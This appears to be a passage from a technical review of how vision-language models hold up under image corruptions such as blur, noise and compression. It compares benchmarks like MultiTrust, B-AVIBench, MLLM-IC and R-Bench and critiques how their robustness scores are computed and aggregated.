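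*MultiTrust* and two later evaluations, *VHELM* (2024) and *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each cover many qualities. *VHELM* runs 22 models on 21 existing datasets, and *MMDT* tests both models that read images and models that generate them. *BenchLMM* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023) tests only changes of style. Unlike the others, *B-AVIBench* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) uses corrupted images for almost half of its test items.

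| Benchmark | What "robustness" covers | Closest test to image corruption | Size of that test | How it enters the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MultiTrust* | Art styles, unusual sensors, restyled text, attacks | Pictures in a "weather" category | 100 images | Own column, then 1/18 of a combined score |
| *MMDT* | Transformed images and text; attacks are a separate heading | Image transformations | 960 questions | One loss for all transformations in the summary |
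| *VHELM* | Typing errors, sketches, unusual images, misleading prompts | VizWiz, counted as visual perception | At most 1,000 questions | Own column, then one of many comparisons |
| *BenchLMM* | Artistic, sensor and application styles | Driving scenes in varied weather | 250 images | Averaged with scenes in good weather |
| *B-AVIBench* | Corruptions, attacks on images and text, social bias | 19 corruptions from ImageNet-C | 145,350 items | Own ranking |

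### Style, sensors and typing errors

Six of the 32 tasks in *MultiTrust* concern robustness, but none of the six adds ordinary noise, blur or compression to a picture that the model has to interpret. Pictures of pure noise appear only as distractions in text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether two questions mean the same thing.

The closest task to a corruption test uses 600 images of everyday objects, 100 from each of six categories: cartoons, handmade objects, paintings, sketches, tattoos and weather. Models caption each image, and GPT-4 judges whether the caption mentions the main object. The 21 models averaged 89.9% on the weather images and 88.4% over all six categories. There are no clean versions of the images, so these scores can't show whether bad weather reduced accuracy. The main object is also usually large enough to recognize in heavy rain.

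The out-of-distribution score gives equal weight to captioning, questions about sensor images such as infrared, X-ray and MRI, and a sentiment task about text. Weather images are one part of the captioning task and count for one eighteenth of the out-of-distribution score. InstructBLIP, for example, scored 96% on the weather images, and its out-of-distribution score works out at 74.1. If it had recognised only half as many of the objects in those images, that score would still be 71.4. Its 91.7% on sentiment also offsets its 41.8 on the sensor images.

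*MultiTrust* counts an attack on an image as failed if the model remarks that the image is noisy or of poor quality, a rule that would also be useful in a corruption test. GPT-4-Vision made such remarks for 29% of the images under one kind of attack, while the average over all the models was 3.2%. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the benchmark's successor, MultiTrust-X, which defines robustness as consistency and resistance under natural and adversarial shifts and perturbations. Blur from a shaking camera would fit that definition, but this doesn't guarantee that the benchmark tests it.

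The out-of-distribution part of *MMDT* has 240 questions on each of four tasks: recognising objects, counting them, naming their attributes and describing where they are. These questions make up roughly 4% of the items for models that read images. Most models lost more than 15% of their performance, and the losses on counting and attributes exceeded 20%. The summary of findings gives these losses for all the transformations together, so they can't be attributed to corruption alone. Xu and colleagues also include distorted text in pictures, but in their hallucination test.

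*VHELM* defines robustness as giving the desired answer when the input text changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as typing errors. Its robustness datasets add sketches, rare scenes and pictures that contradict common knowledge. VizWiz, which contains badly taken photographs, is instead one of four datasets under visual perception. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on it and 84.4% on VQAv2, while Claude 3 Opus scored 45.2% and 75.0%. The wider gap for Claude 3 Opus could come from trouble with bad photographs or from how it words its answers, since the scoring program accepts only answers that match the key.

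The overall ranking in *VHELM* uses the mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another model picked at random on a given measure. This hides any weakness that the models share. If bad photographs lowered every model's score by 20 points, no win rate would change. The reported win rates also need checking. The paper lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o as winning every robustness comparison, but nine other models scored higher than its 81.5% on the sketches and rare scenes.

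*BenchLMM* has about 2,270 images in three groups: artistic styles, sensors other than ordinary cameras, and specialised uses such as satellite pictures. Its 250 driving scenes cover various weather conditions, but the benchmark reports only one score for all of them. ChatGPT marks each answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to the reference. *MultiTrust* compared these marks with human ratings on a small sample and found an average correlation of 0.62, and only 0.37 for GPT-4-Vision's answers. Using GPT-4 as the grader with a new prompt raised the average to 0.91.

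Most of the artistic images also differ in content from the ordinary photographs used as the baseline. Cai, Song and colleagues partly controlled for this by having DALL-E 3, an image generator, redraw the baseline photographs in five styles. InstructBLIP 13B scored 72.7% on the photographs, 58.9% on the collected artworks and 64.0% on the redrawn pictures, so more than a third of its apparent loss may be due to different content. But LLaVA-1.5 13B did slightly worse on the redrawn pictures than on the artworks. An image generator can also change details that the questions ask about, which would unfairly lower scores on the redrawn pictures.

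### Corruptions in B-AVIBench

Zhang, Shao and colleagues started from 2,550 questions on ten tasks, including classifying and counting objects, reading text, captioning and visual question answering. They applied 19 ImageNet-C corruptions at three strengths (levels 1, 3 and 5 of the original five), which gives 2,550 × 19 × 3 = 145,350 items. The rest of the benchmark's approximately 316,000 items are images that an algorithm has optimised against a model, prompts with altered wording, and questions that test for social bias. The paper calls all of these attacks, although the 19 corruptions are not optimised against a model.

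Fourteen open models from 2023 and early 2024 took the corruption test. The score is the share of its clean score that a model keeps:

| Models | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, Otter | 0.93 |
| BLIP-2, OpenFlamingo-V2 | 0.91 |
| PandaGPT | 0.90 |
| InternLM-XComposer | 0.89 |
| InstructBLIP, MoE-LLaVA | 0.88 |
| LLaVA | 0.87 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VPGTrans, LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 0.86 |
| ShareGPT4V | 0.85 |
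| mPLUG-Owl | 0.83 |

MiniGPT-4 and Otter have the same top score to two decimals, although MiniGPT-4 is usually named the winner. mPLUG-Owl came last, with an average loss of 17%.

Elastic transforms lowered scores the most, by an average of 18% of the clean score, followed by glass blur at 17% and defocus blur and shot noise at 16% each. Elastic transforms and glass blur were also especially damaging to the newer models in VLM-RobustBench. Fog and brightness lowered scores by 2% each and changes in saturation by 1%. Frost did not lower them, which is surprising because ImageNet-C's frost covers parts of the photograph with ice crystals.

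### Why the weakest models can come first

The 14 models are ranked by accuracy retained, or something close to it. The printed formula divides the loss on each question by the clean score on that question, which is impossible when the clean score is zero. The average must therefore run over whole tasks, or only over questions with a clean score above zero. Either way, a model gets no credit for answering more questions correctly on clean images. LLaVA and MoE-LLaVA scored zero on the object-hallucination questions with uncorrupted images, so corruption could not lower their scores on those questions.

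Guessing gives weak models a further advantage. Suppose, as before, that corruption makes a model guess afresh on a share $r$ of the questions, with a chance $g$ of being right. If its clean accuracy is $a$, it loses this share of its score:

$$\frac{a - a'}{a} = r\left(1 - \frac{g}{a}\right)$$

The loss grows with $a$, so the same disturbance removes a larger share of an accurate model's score than of a poor model's.

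*B-AVIBench* has no table of clean scores, but the ordinary photographs in *BenchLMM* give a rough idea of them for three models that both benchmarks tested with the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Multiplying the two figures gives an estimated score on corrupted images:

| Model | Score on ordinary photographs | Share kept under corruption | Estimated corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
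| MiniGPT-4 | 45.6% | 0.93 | 42% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.9% | 0.88 | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.2% | 0.86 | 61% |

The most "robust" of the three would answer far fewer questions correctly on corrupted images than the other two. If corruption made every model guess on a fifth of four-option questions, the formula predicts a loss of 9% for MiniGPT-4 and 13% for LLaVA-1.5. The measured losses were 7% and 14%. A little over half of the gap between the measured losses could therefore arise even if corruption affected both models equally, although the two benchmarks contain different questions and many of them are not multiple choice.

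There is some evidence against this explanation. Zhang, Shao and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the models' clean scores and their robustness to corruptions. They also report that models with fewer trained parameters withstood corruption better. The models ranged from MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only 3.1 million parameters to connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, to ShareGPT4V, with 7.5 billion. The researchers don't separate this pattern from differences in clean accuracy, which more training usually raises.

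### How an average hides the difference

*B-AVIBench* publishes four separate rankings and never combines them. If it did, the difference between the best and the worst model under corruption would disappear:

| Test | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruptions | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Optimised attacks on images | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| **Average of the two image tests** | **0.51** | **0.51** |
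| Attacks on the text | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Social bias | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| **Average of all four** | **0.52** | **0.56** |

The models tie on average across the two image tests, but mPLUG-Owl has the higher average across all four tests. Neither average would help someone choose a model for a dirty camera, and the second would mislead them by favoring mPLUG-Owl.

MiniGPT-4's near-total failure under attack also casts doubt on its first place in the corruption test. The attack adds increasing Gaussian noise until the model's answer scores zero, then searches for a smaller change that still produces a zero, using up to 1,500 queries per image. On the perception and hallucination tasks, the attack succeeded against MiniGPT-4 every time, and the smallest changes it found averaged 0.00 in size after rounding. A change that small can hardly damage a picture. It is more likely that MiniGPT-4's answers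 vary between runs, and that repeated queries eventually produce a wrong one. In the corruption test, the same instability would turn some wrong answers into right ones, and if the score averages over whole tasks, those gains would offset part of the loss from corruption.

### What developers report

*VHELM* lists which qualities of its 22 models had already been tested in a benchmark paper, the developer's technical report or a launch post. Fifteen models had a published test of knowledge, but only four had one of robustness: GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, the smaller IDEFICS model and Qwen-VL-Chat. These four models may not have been tested on corrupted images, because *VHELM* defines robustness broadly, and someone other than the developers may have run the tests.

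The list dates from 2024, and there is no firm evidence on whether the system cards of the leading 2026 models, or government evaluations of them, include corrupted images. Outside researchers produced the paired results that exist for recent closed models, such as the *BRUCE* tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

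## Which tasks lose the most accuracy

Tasks that depend on small details, such as reading a product label, seem to lose the most accuracy under corruption, and questions about the scene as a whole the least. The evidence for a finer ranking is weak because most papers compare tasks that also differ in their images, their scoring rules and how easily a model can guess the answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

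The cleanest comparison asks different kinds of question about the same picture, as with the blurred bus, whose colour is still visible but whose number isn't. If the tasks use different pictures, the corruptions should at least be equally strong, which using the same program settings doesn't guarantee. For example, moving pixels by four positions distorts the scene twice as much in a photograph 500 pixels wide as in one 1,000 pixels wide.

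The drop also needs adjusting for answers that a model can give without seeing the picture. *ChEF* counts only accuracy above random guessing, and Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the visual gain. In this invented example, two tasks lose the same number of points:

| | Questions about objects | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 45% |
| Accuracy without the image | 40% | 33% |
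| Accuracy on corrupted images | 76% | 36% |
| Accuracy drop | 9 points | 9 points |
| Share of the visual gain lost | 20% | 75% |

Corrupting the images removed most of the accuracy they added on reasoning questions, but only a fifth of what they added on questions about objects.

Two benchmarks from 2026 meet some of these conditions. MMD-Bench, from *CLEAR*, applies the same 16 corruptions at three strengths to every picture in six existing benchmarks. The questions in one of the six were checked to confirm that nobody could answer them without the picture.

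In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that take text, pictures and sound. They used 273 questions, most of them about short videos, and kept the answer options and answer key the same under every corruption. Reviewers discarded about a fifth of the corrupted pictures and sounds because people could no longer interpret them. At the strongest level, visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 10.6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 15.6. At low resolution, both models scored less than a point higher than on clean input. Questions about social situations and events apparently need little fine detail.

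### Reading text and reasoning about objects

Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) compared two tasks in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*. TextVQA-C has 5,000 questions that require reading text in a photograph, such as the year on a calendar. GQA-C has 12,578 questions about objects, their attributes and their positions, such as whether the sky is overcast. They applied the same 19 corruptions to both sets at five severities and tested one model, LLaVA-1.5 (2023).

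These are the results at the highest severity, in percent. Whole numbers are approximate, because Usama and colleagues describe them from graphs:

| Corruption | TextVQA-C | Drop, points | GQA-C | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | | 62.5 | |
| Pixelation | 45 | 12.5 | 45 | 17.5 |
| Zoom blur | 45 | 12.5 | 51 | 11.5 |
| Elastic transform | 51.6 | 5.9 | 49.3 | 13.2 |
| Contrast change | 51.6 | 5.9 | 52.7 | 9.8 |
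| Impulse noise | 53 | 4.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Frost | 53 | 4.5 | 53 | 9.5 |
| Speckle noise | 54 | 3.5 | 54 | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | 56 | 1.5 | 50 | 12.5 |

Usama and colleagues conclude that blur and snow harm text reading most, while frost and impulse noise are especially harmful to reasoning about objects. Their results support only part of this. Zoom blur did hurt text reading badly, but so did pixelation. On GQA-C, frost did less damage than pixelation, elastic transforms, glass blur, impulse noise or zoom blur. Their overall analysis also lists glass blur as one of the two worst corruptions for text, but in their detailed results it is the least harmful type of blur, leaving accuracy at 56%.

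Zoom blur was the most consistently damaging image corruption. It did the most damage in most of the MMRobustness tests and lowered robustness the most in *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, which used the same corruptions on several tasks.

Every corruption in the table except zoom blur lowered accuracy more on GQA-C than on TextVQA-C, although small print should be easier to obscure than large objects. Some of that gap may come from the baseline. At the mildest severity, glass blur, elastic transforms and contrast changes all left GQA-C accuracy between 58% and 59%, about four points below the clean score. On TextVQA-C, contrast changes and two kinds of noise left accuracy within about half a point of the clean score. Three unrelated corruptions are unlikely to cause the same drop at their mildest level, so the clean GQA run may have differed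 in some other way. From the mildest to the strongest level, contrast changes lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount on both benchmarks, 6.3 points on GQA-C and 5.8 on TextVQA-C.

The scoring rules also differ. TextVQA-C accepts any of several human answers, while GQA-C accepts only one.

### Testing the frequency explanation

Usama and colleagues explain their results by spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of patterns, from coarse ones (low frequency) to fine ones (high frequency). At frequency $f$, a blur multiplies the picture's content by a factor $\hat{K}(f)$, and noise adds its own content $\hat{n}(f)$:

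$$\text{blur: } \hat{x}'(f) = \hat{K}(f)\,\hat{x}(f) \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \hat{x}'(f) = \hat{x}(f) + \hat{n}(f)$$

For most blurs, $\hat{K}$ is close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones, so coarse shapes remain and fine detail disappears. Noise that is independent across pixels is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so noise also obscures fine detail first.

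Vision encoders like the one in LLaVA mix information between image patches through self-attention, which computes weighted averages. Usama and colleagues argue that this averaging makes the model favour low frequencies, so it should cope with corruptions that preserve coarse structure, such as JPEG compression, and struggle with those that add fine patterns, such as impulse noise.

The JPEG result fits the explanation, but the argument about noise is backwards. A system that averages away fine detail should also average away fine noise, so impulse noise should be one of the less harmful corruptions. Usama and colleagues also use the explanation to account for opposite results with glass blur. They write that it barely affects text reading because it preserves coarse structure, but harms object reasoning because it weakens the middle frequencies. They did not measure frequencies, and although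 they claim that convolutional networks behave differently, they tested no model with a different kind of encoder. A direct test would remove one band of frequencies at a time from clean pictures and measure accuracy on both tasks.

Image size may be a simpler explanation for the glass blur result, as it may be for retrieval in MMRobustness. TextVQA's photographs are typically about 1,000 pixels wide and GQA's about 500, and LLaVA-1.5 shrinks both to 336 pixels. If the program corrupts the full-size picture, a four-pixel shift becomes about 1.3 pixels on TextVQA and 2.7 on GQA. Shrinking doesn't remove zoom blur or pixelation, the two corruptions that did the most damage to text reading.

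TextVQA-C may also understate how much corruption harms LLaVA-1.5's reading. The TextVQA test files from LLaVA-1.5's developers add to each question the words that a text-recognition program found in the original picture. If Usama and colleagues used those files, the model could copy many answers from the prompt however blurred the picture was.

Models lost more accuracy on Garg and colleagues' real photographs of household products. Even the two closed models lost about 24 points when they had to name the exact product variety from a badly photographed label.

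### Capabilities in MLLM-IC

Qiu and colleagues built MLLM-IC to compare capabilities directly. It pairs each of 40 corruption types with each of 34 narrow capabilities, which are grouped into five broader ones. A smaller version for quick tests has 50 questions for each narrow capability, 1,700 in all, or 8.4% of the full set. It cuts the time to test one model from 75 hours to 6.3 on eight graphics cards.

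These are the average scores of 11 models on corrupted pictures in the smaller version. The models include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 7B:

| Capability | What the questions require | Accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Global context sensing | Judging the atmosphere or layout of the whole scene | 69.4% |
| Instance and part recognition | Identifying objects and their parts | 61.8% |
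| Logical reasoning | Deducing, predicting and comparing from what the picture shows | 61.6% |
| Knowledge reasoning | Combining the picture with outside knowledge | 53.6% |
| Spatial perception | Judging positions and orientations | 53.0% |

These scores may only show which questions are harder, so they don't establish that spatial perception is the most fragile capability. The supplement's table gives overall accuracy on clean pictures (65.0%, against 60.1% on corrupted ones) but doesn't break it down by capability. A capability that scores 53% on corrupted pictures may have scored 54% or 70% on clean ones.

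The average loss of 4.9 points also slightly underestimates the damage, because one of the 11 models, MiniGPT-4, was guessing. It scored 27.7% on clean pictures and 28.3% on corrupted ones, so corruption could hardly lower its score. Without MiniGPT-4, the average loss is 5.5 points.

Qiu and colleagues report losses by capability for DeepSeek-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, measured as the drop in performance from the first severity level to the fifth. Blur lowered performance on instance and part recognition by 0.25 and on spatial perception by 0.17. Geometric transformations hardly affected global context sensing. This pattern is plausible, since telling similar birds or car parts apart takes fine detail that blur removes, while a street is still recognizable after a slight rotation. But the results cover only one model and exclude any loss already present at the first level. Qiu and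 colleagues note that the mechanisms remain unexplored.

Differences between corruptions are clearer, because every type applies to the same questions. Each loss here is the clean average minus the average under that group of corruptions:

| Corruption group | Average loss, points |
|---|---|
| Blur | 9.9 |
| Compression | 8.8 |
| Texture changes | 8.3 |
| Noise | 7.0 |
| Shape changes | 5.7 |
| Occlusion | 3.5 |
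| Weather | 3.1 |
| Colour | 1.8 |
| Geometric transformations | 1.1 |

Compression reduced performance far more in Qiu and colleagues' tests than in VLM-RobustBench, where JPEG quality 20 lowered scores by less than a point. The difference is probably due to the strength settings. For settings with a fixed range, such as JPEG quality, Qiu and colleagues divided the whole range into five levels, so their strongest level may be well below quality 20. How robust a task looks to compression can therefore depend on the suite.

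### Perception and reasoning tests

The two benchmarks that Saxena and colleagues used represent perception (MMBench) and university-level reasoning (MMMU-Pro). All nine directly answering models took both tests under the same 133 settings:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Average accuracy without images | 41.5% | 24.1% |
| Average visual gain, points | 46.7 | 11.9 |
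| Average drop over all settings, points | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Largest drop, range over the models, points | 26.3 to 33.9 | 5.6 to 14.5 |
| Largest drop, average over the models, points | 30.7 | 9.4 |
| Average largest drop divided by average visual gain | 66% | 79% |

Models lose far fewer percentage points on the reasoning test, MMMU-Pro, but they got two thirds of their accuracy there from the question text and general knowledge, so corrupting the picture could not lower it much.

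Relative corruption error, which adjusts for this, reverses the order of the two tests. At the low, middle and high levels it averaged 1.6%, 4.0% and 9.7% on MMBench and 2.7%, 6.3% and 13.0% on MMMU-Pro. These results weaken the idea that reasoning protects a model from corrupted images. They don't prove that reasoning is more fragile, because the visual gain on MMMU-Pro is small enough for a few questions to change the percentages noticeably.

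Adjusting for visual gain reverses the comparison for vertical flips. Saxena and colleagues write that spatial transforms harm perception far more than reasoning, and a vertical flip did lower accuracy by fewer points on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench. But it removed 35% of the visual gain on MMMU-Pro and only 22% on MMBench. Colour inversion still harms reasoning less after the adjustment, removing 12% of the gain on MMMU-Pro and 22% on MMBench, presumably because many diagrams and charts keep their meaning when their colours change.

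If small drops on MMMU-Pro came from models not using the pictures, the drops should grow as a model learns to use them. Results from models that reason before answering fit this explanation well. Reasoning raised the clean MMMU-Pro score of Qwen3-VL 4B from 31.5% to 43.5%, and its largest drop rose from 7.4 to 19.1 points. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the largest drop rose from 9.0 to 23.1 points. On MMBench, where the models were already using the pictures, the largest drops rose by only 3.2 and 0.6 points. However, Saxena and colleagues don't report the visual gain of the reasoning versions. These versions also choose their words with some randomness, which tends to inflate the largest of 133 drops.

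Breaking the scores down by question type gives a less certain picture. The largest average losses on MMBench were for these types:

- image style, such as photograph or painting (5.3 points)
- comparing attributes (5.3)
- charts and other structured images with text (4.8)
- social relations (4.6)
- relations in nature (4.5)

The result for image style may partly be a labelling problem, since inverting or solarising a photograph changes its style. MMBench's separate type for reading text is not among the five, perhaps because the text in those pictures is large.

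On MMMU-Pro, art (4.8 points) and music (3.9) lost the most accuracy. Both subjects often require a close look at a painting or sheet music. But the benchmark has only about 18 questions per subject (532 across 30 subjects), so a single question changes a subject's accuracy by more than five points in any one setting.

### Multiple choice, short answers and captions

*R-Bench* scores the same three tasks for every model, and the 20 models did best on multiple choice, then on short answers, then on captions. The researchers conclude that corruption is more likely to cause errors as the output becomes more complex. The human scores and the trend across corruption strengths don't support this:

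| Task | GPT-4o, corrupted | People, corrupted | GPT-4o as share of people | Average fall from low to high strength, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.735 | 0.909 | 81% | 5 to 6 points |
| Short answers | 0.712 | 0.678 | 105% | about 1 point |
| Captions | 0.414 | 0.425 | 97% | about 2 points |

Even people score only about 0.4 on captions, so the order of the three tasks at least partly reflects the scoring scale. Compared with people, GPT-4o was weakest on multiple choice and slightly ahead on short answers, where people answered open questions in varied ways.

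Multiple choice also lost the most as the corruption grew stronger, falling five to six points from its accuracy under the mildest corruption, not from its accuracy on clean pictures. The range allows for columns that appear to be swapped in the published table. This result is only suggestive, because each strength has its own set of about 165 multiple-choice questions, and some sets may be harder than others.

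R-Bench's average scores can't show whether captioning is more fragile than answering questions. A new test could settle this by using the same facts about each picture in all three formats. For a picture of a numbered bus, a multiple-choice question could offer 41 and 47, a short-answer question could ask for the number, and the caption score could depend on whether the caption mentions it. Each format would still need its own scores on clean pictures and with no picture.

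### The tasks side by side

The drops in this table come from different models, corruption types and corruption strengths, so the last column matters more than small differences between the numbers. The rows on retrieval, driving and medicine use results from earlier sections.

| Task | Typical drop | Worst corruption | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs (TextVQA-C) | About 2 to 13 points at the highest severity | Zoom blur and pixelation | Weak: one model from 2023 that may have had the text in its prompt, though newer models lost more on real photographs of product labels |
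| Objects and their relations (GQA-C) | About 8 to 18 points at the highest severity | Pixelation | Weak: one model from 2023 and a doubtful clean score |
| Recognising objects and parts (MLLM-IC) | 0.25 from the mildest to the strongest blur (DeepSeek-VL) | Blur | Weak: losses for one model |
| Judging the whole scene (MLLM-IC) | Very small under geometric changes | Unclear | Weak: losses for one model |
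| General perception (MMBench) | 2.5 points on average, 31 at worst | Upsampling, which may crop the picture | Good: nine models and a large visual gain |
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 1 point on average, 9 at worst | Zoom blur, upsampling and elastic transforms | Good for the size of the drop, poor as a sign of robustness |
| Captions (R-Bench) | About 2 points from low to high strength | Unclear | Weak: a scale on which people score 0.425 |
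| Videos and pictures with sound | 9 to 16 points under strong noise (Gemini models) | Noise | Moderate: 14 models but only 273 questions |
| Image-text retrieval | 11 points of Recall@1 at the highest severity | Zoom blur in older tests, often cropping or shrinking in newer ones | Good: no question text gives the answer away |
| Driving scenes | 5 to 13 points under glare, for models that use the pictures | Glare | Moderate: many models barely use the pictures |
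| Medical scans | About 4 points | Scanner artefacts | Moderate: 40 models, but mostly simulated faults |

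## Which model families lose the most accuracy

In VLM-RobustBench, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 lost more accuracy under corruption than Qwen3-VL and Molmo2, but the gaps average only about a point. Models from the same developers rank in a different order on other benchmarks.

### Four open families on the same questions

Saxena and colleagues gave the same corrupted pictures to nine models that answer directly, so their results are the easiest to compare across families. These are the MMBench results, with the range across each family's models. The average drop is each model's mean RCE multiplied by its visual gain.

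| Family | Clean accuracy | Average drop, points | Share of visual gain lost | Severe-failure rate | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4B, 8B, 30B) | 88.4–90.7% | 1.7–2.5 | 3.5–5.2% | 3.8–5.3% | 62.9–77.5% |
| Molmo2 (4B, 8B) | 88.4–88.5% | 2.1–2.4 | 4.4–5.5% | 4.5% | 78.2–79.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 85.3% | 2.8 | 6.4% | 8.3% | 100% (reference) |
| InternVL3.5 (4B, 8B, 14B) | 86.3–89.1% | 2.7–3.5 | 6.0–7.7% | 8.3–9.8% | 81.2–98.3% |

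Severe failures occurred in 5 of the 133 settings for the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models and in 13 for the smallest InternVL3.5 model. Every InternVL3.5 model lost more accuracy on average than any Qwen3-VL model, but the closest pair differ by only one or two questions out of 869. Qwen3-VL 30B has the best mean corruption error (mCE), which mostly follows clean accuracy on this test. The only Gemma 3 model tested was the 12B, so its results may not apply to the whole family.

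The families differ much more on some corruptions than on others. These are the MMBench losses at the high setting, in points:

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 28.7 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 30.6 |
| Elastic transform | 25.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Solarisation | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
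| Shot noise | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Downsampling | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |

Upsampling and elastic transforms did similar damage to all four families. Shot noise separated them most clearly. Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points and Qwen3-VL lost 5.12, and a gap of that size has a margin of error of only three or four points. Saxena and colleagues write that each family has its own vulnerability "fingerprint", but also that most catastrophic failures are common to all of them. Both statements fit the table, since the families share the largest losses and differ on the moderate ones.

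Counting only the correct answers that became wrong under corruption changes the ranking. On MMBench, Molmo2 8B lost the fewest, an average of 3.2% of all questions, compared with 3.7% for Qwen3-VL 30B and 5.5% for Gemma 3. Qwen3-VL 30B still had a smaller net drop in accuracy than Molmo2 8B because corruption also changed 1.7% of its answers from wrong to right, compared with 0.8% for Molmo2 8B.

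On MMMU-Pro, Gemma 3 lost the most accuracy, an average of 2.6 points. Even mild darkening lowered its score by 3.7 points, and only 12 of the 42 mildest corruptions lowered it by a point or less. The average drop is only about eight questions if 324 were scored, so part of it may come from a clean score that was high by chance. Qwen3-VL 4B probably had the opposite problem, a clean score that was too low.

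### Models that reason before answering

Saxena and colleagues also tested two ways of making Qwen3-VL reason. They asked the ordinary models to think step by step, and they tested separate "Thinking" versions, which Alibaba trained to reason at length. Drops are averages over all 133 settings, in points:

| Model | Mode | MMBench clean | MMBench drop | MMMU-Pro clean | MMMU-Pro drop | MMMU-Pro corrupted |
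|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Direct answer | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Thinking version | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Direct answer | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Thinking version | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 | 46.2% |

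On MMBench, reasoning hardly changed how much accuracy models lost on corrupted images. On MMMU-Pro, the Thinking versions lost more points than the models that answered directly, but they were still 9 to 12 points more accurate on corrupted images. This makes them the better choice for such images.

The Thinking versions' advantage almost disappears under the worst corruption. The 8B Thinking version lost 23.1 points under the strongest upsampling, falling to 26.9%, while the direct version's worst result was 26.2%. The corresponding figures for the 4B model are 24.4% and 24.1%. The direct versions scored about 24% with no image, so reasoning seems to add very little once a corruption has removed the visual evidence.

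### What could explain the gaps between families

Whether models with higher clean accuracy lose more under corruption depends on the benchmark. On MMBench, the more accurate of the nine models lost slightly less (a correlation of about −0.5 between clean accuracy and average drop). On MMMU-Pro they lost more (+0.5), and among the 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested on Bench-C the correlation is about +0.9. Weak models have few right answers to lose on these two harder tests, whereas all nine models started between 85% and 91% on MMBench. The fairest comparison is between models with nearly equal clean scores. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL 4B (88.4%), Molmo2 8B (88.4%) and InternVL3.5 8B (89.1%) lost 1.9, 2.1 and 3.3 points on average, so clean accuracy doesn't explain InternVL's larger loss.

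Size explains little either. Saxena and colleagues fitted a line within each family to estimate how the average drop changes when the number of parameters grows tenfold:

| Family | Change on MMBench, points | Change on MMMU-Pro, points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | −0.38 | +2.95 |
| InternVL3.5 | −1.44 | −0.94 |
| Molmo2 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

Five of the six slopes suggest that larger models lose less accuracy, but each slope is fitted to only two or three models. The sign of the sixth, for Qwen3-VL on MMMU-Pro, depends on how size is measured. Qwen3-VL 30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Counting only active parameters makes it the smallest of the three models and changes the slope from about +3 to about −2.

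#### The vision encoder

The best evidence about the vision encoder comes from an experiment that changes it inside one model. In an appendix, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* compares the ordinary CLIP encoder with four others in LLaVA, under the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. FARE and Sim-CLIP are CLIP encoders that other researchers had hardened against attacks while keeping their output close to the original's. AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L were adversarially trained on a much larger collection of images and text.

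The paper gives the share of the score that each version lost between the mildest and the strongest severity. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the losses are:

| Vision encoder | Captions (COCO) | Questions (VQAv2) | Questions needing outside knowledge (OKVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 13% | 13% |
| AdvXL-G | 34% | 14% | 15% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 36% | 14% | 13% |
| Sim-CLIP | 49% | 18% | 19% |
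| FARE | 52% | 18% | 19% |

Changing the encoder can double the loss on captions, and it also changes which corruptions do the most damage. Reduced contrast lowered the CLIP version's caption score by 31% and the four hardened versions' scores by 94% to 96%. On the outside-knowledge questions, glass blur hurt CLIP more, lowering its score by 36%, compared with 19% to 30% for the hardened encoders. In VLM-RobustBench, too, some corruptions harm one of the four model families far more than another.

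Two things limit the comparison. The paper describes FARE and Sim-CLIP as encoders to plug into an already trained model, whereas the researchers trained LLaVA together with the AdvXL encoders. If the corruption tests used the models in this form, some of the gap comes from this difference in training. Hardened encoders are also unusual, and the encoders in ordinary commercial and open models probably differ less from each other.

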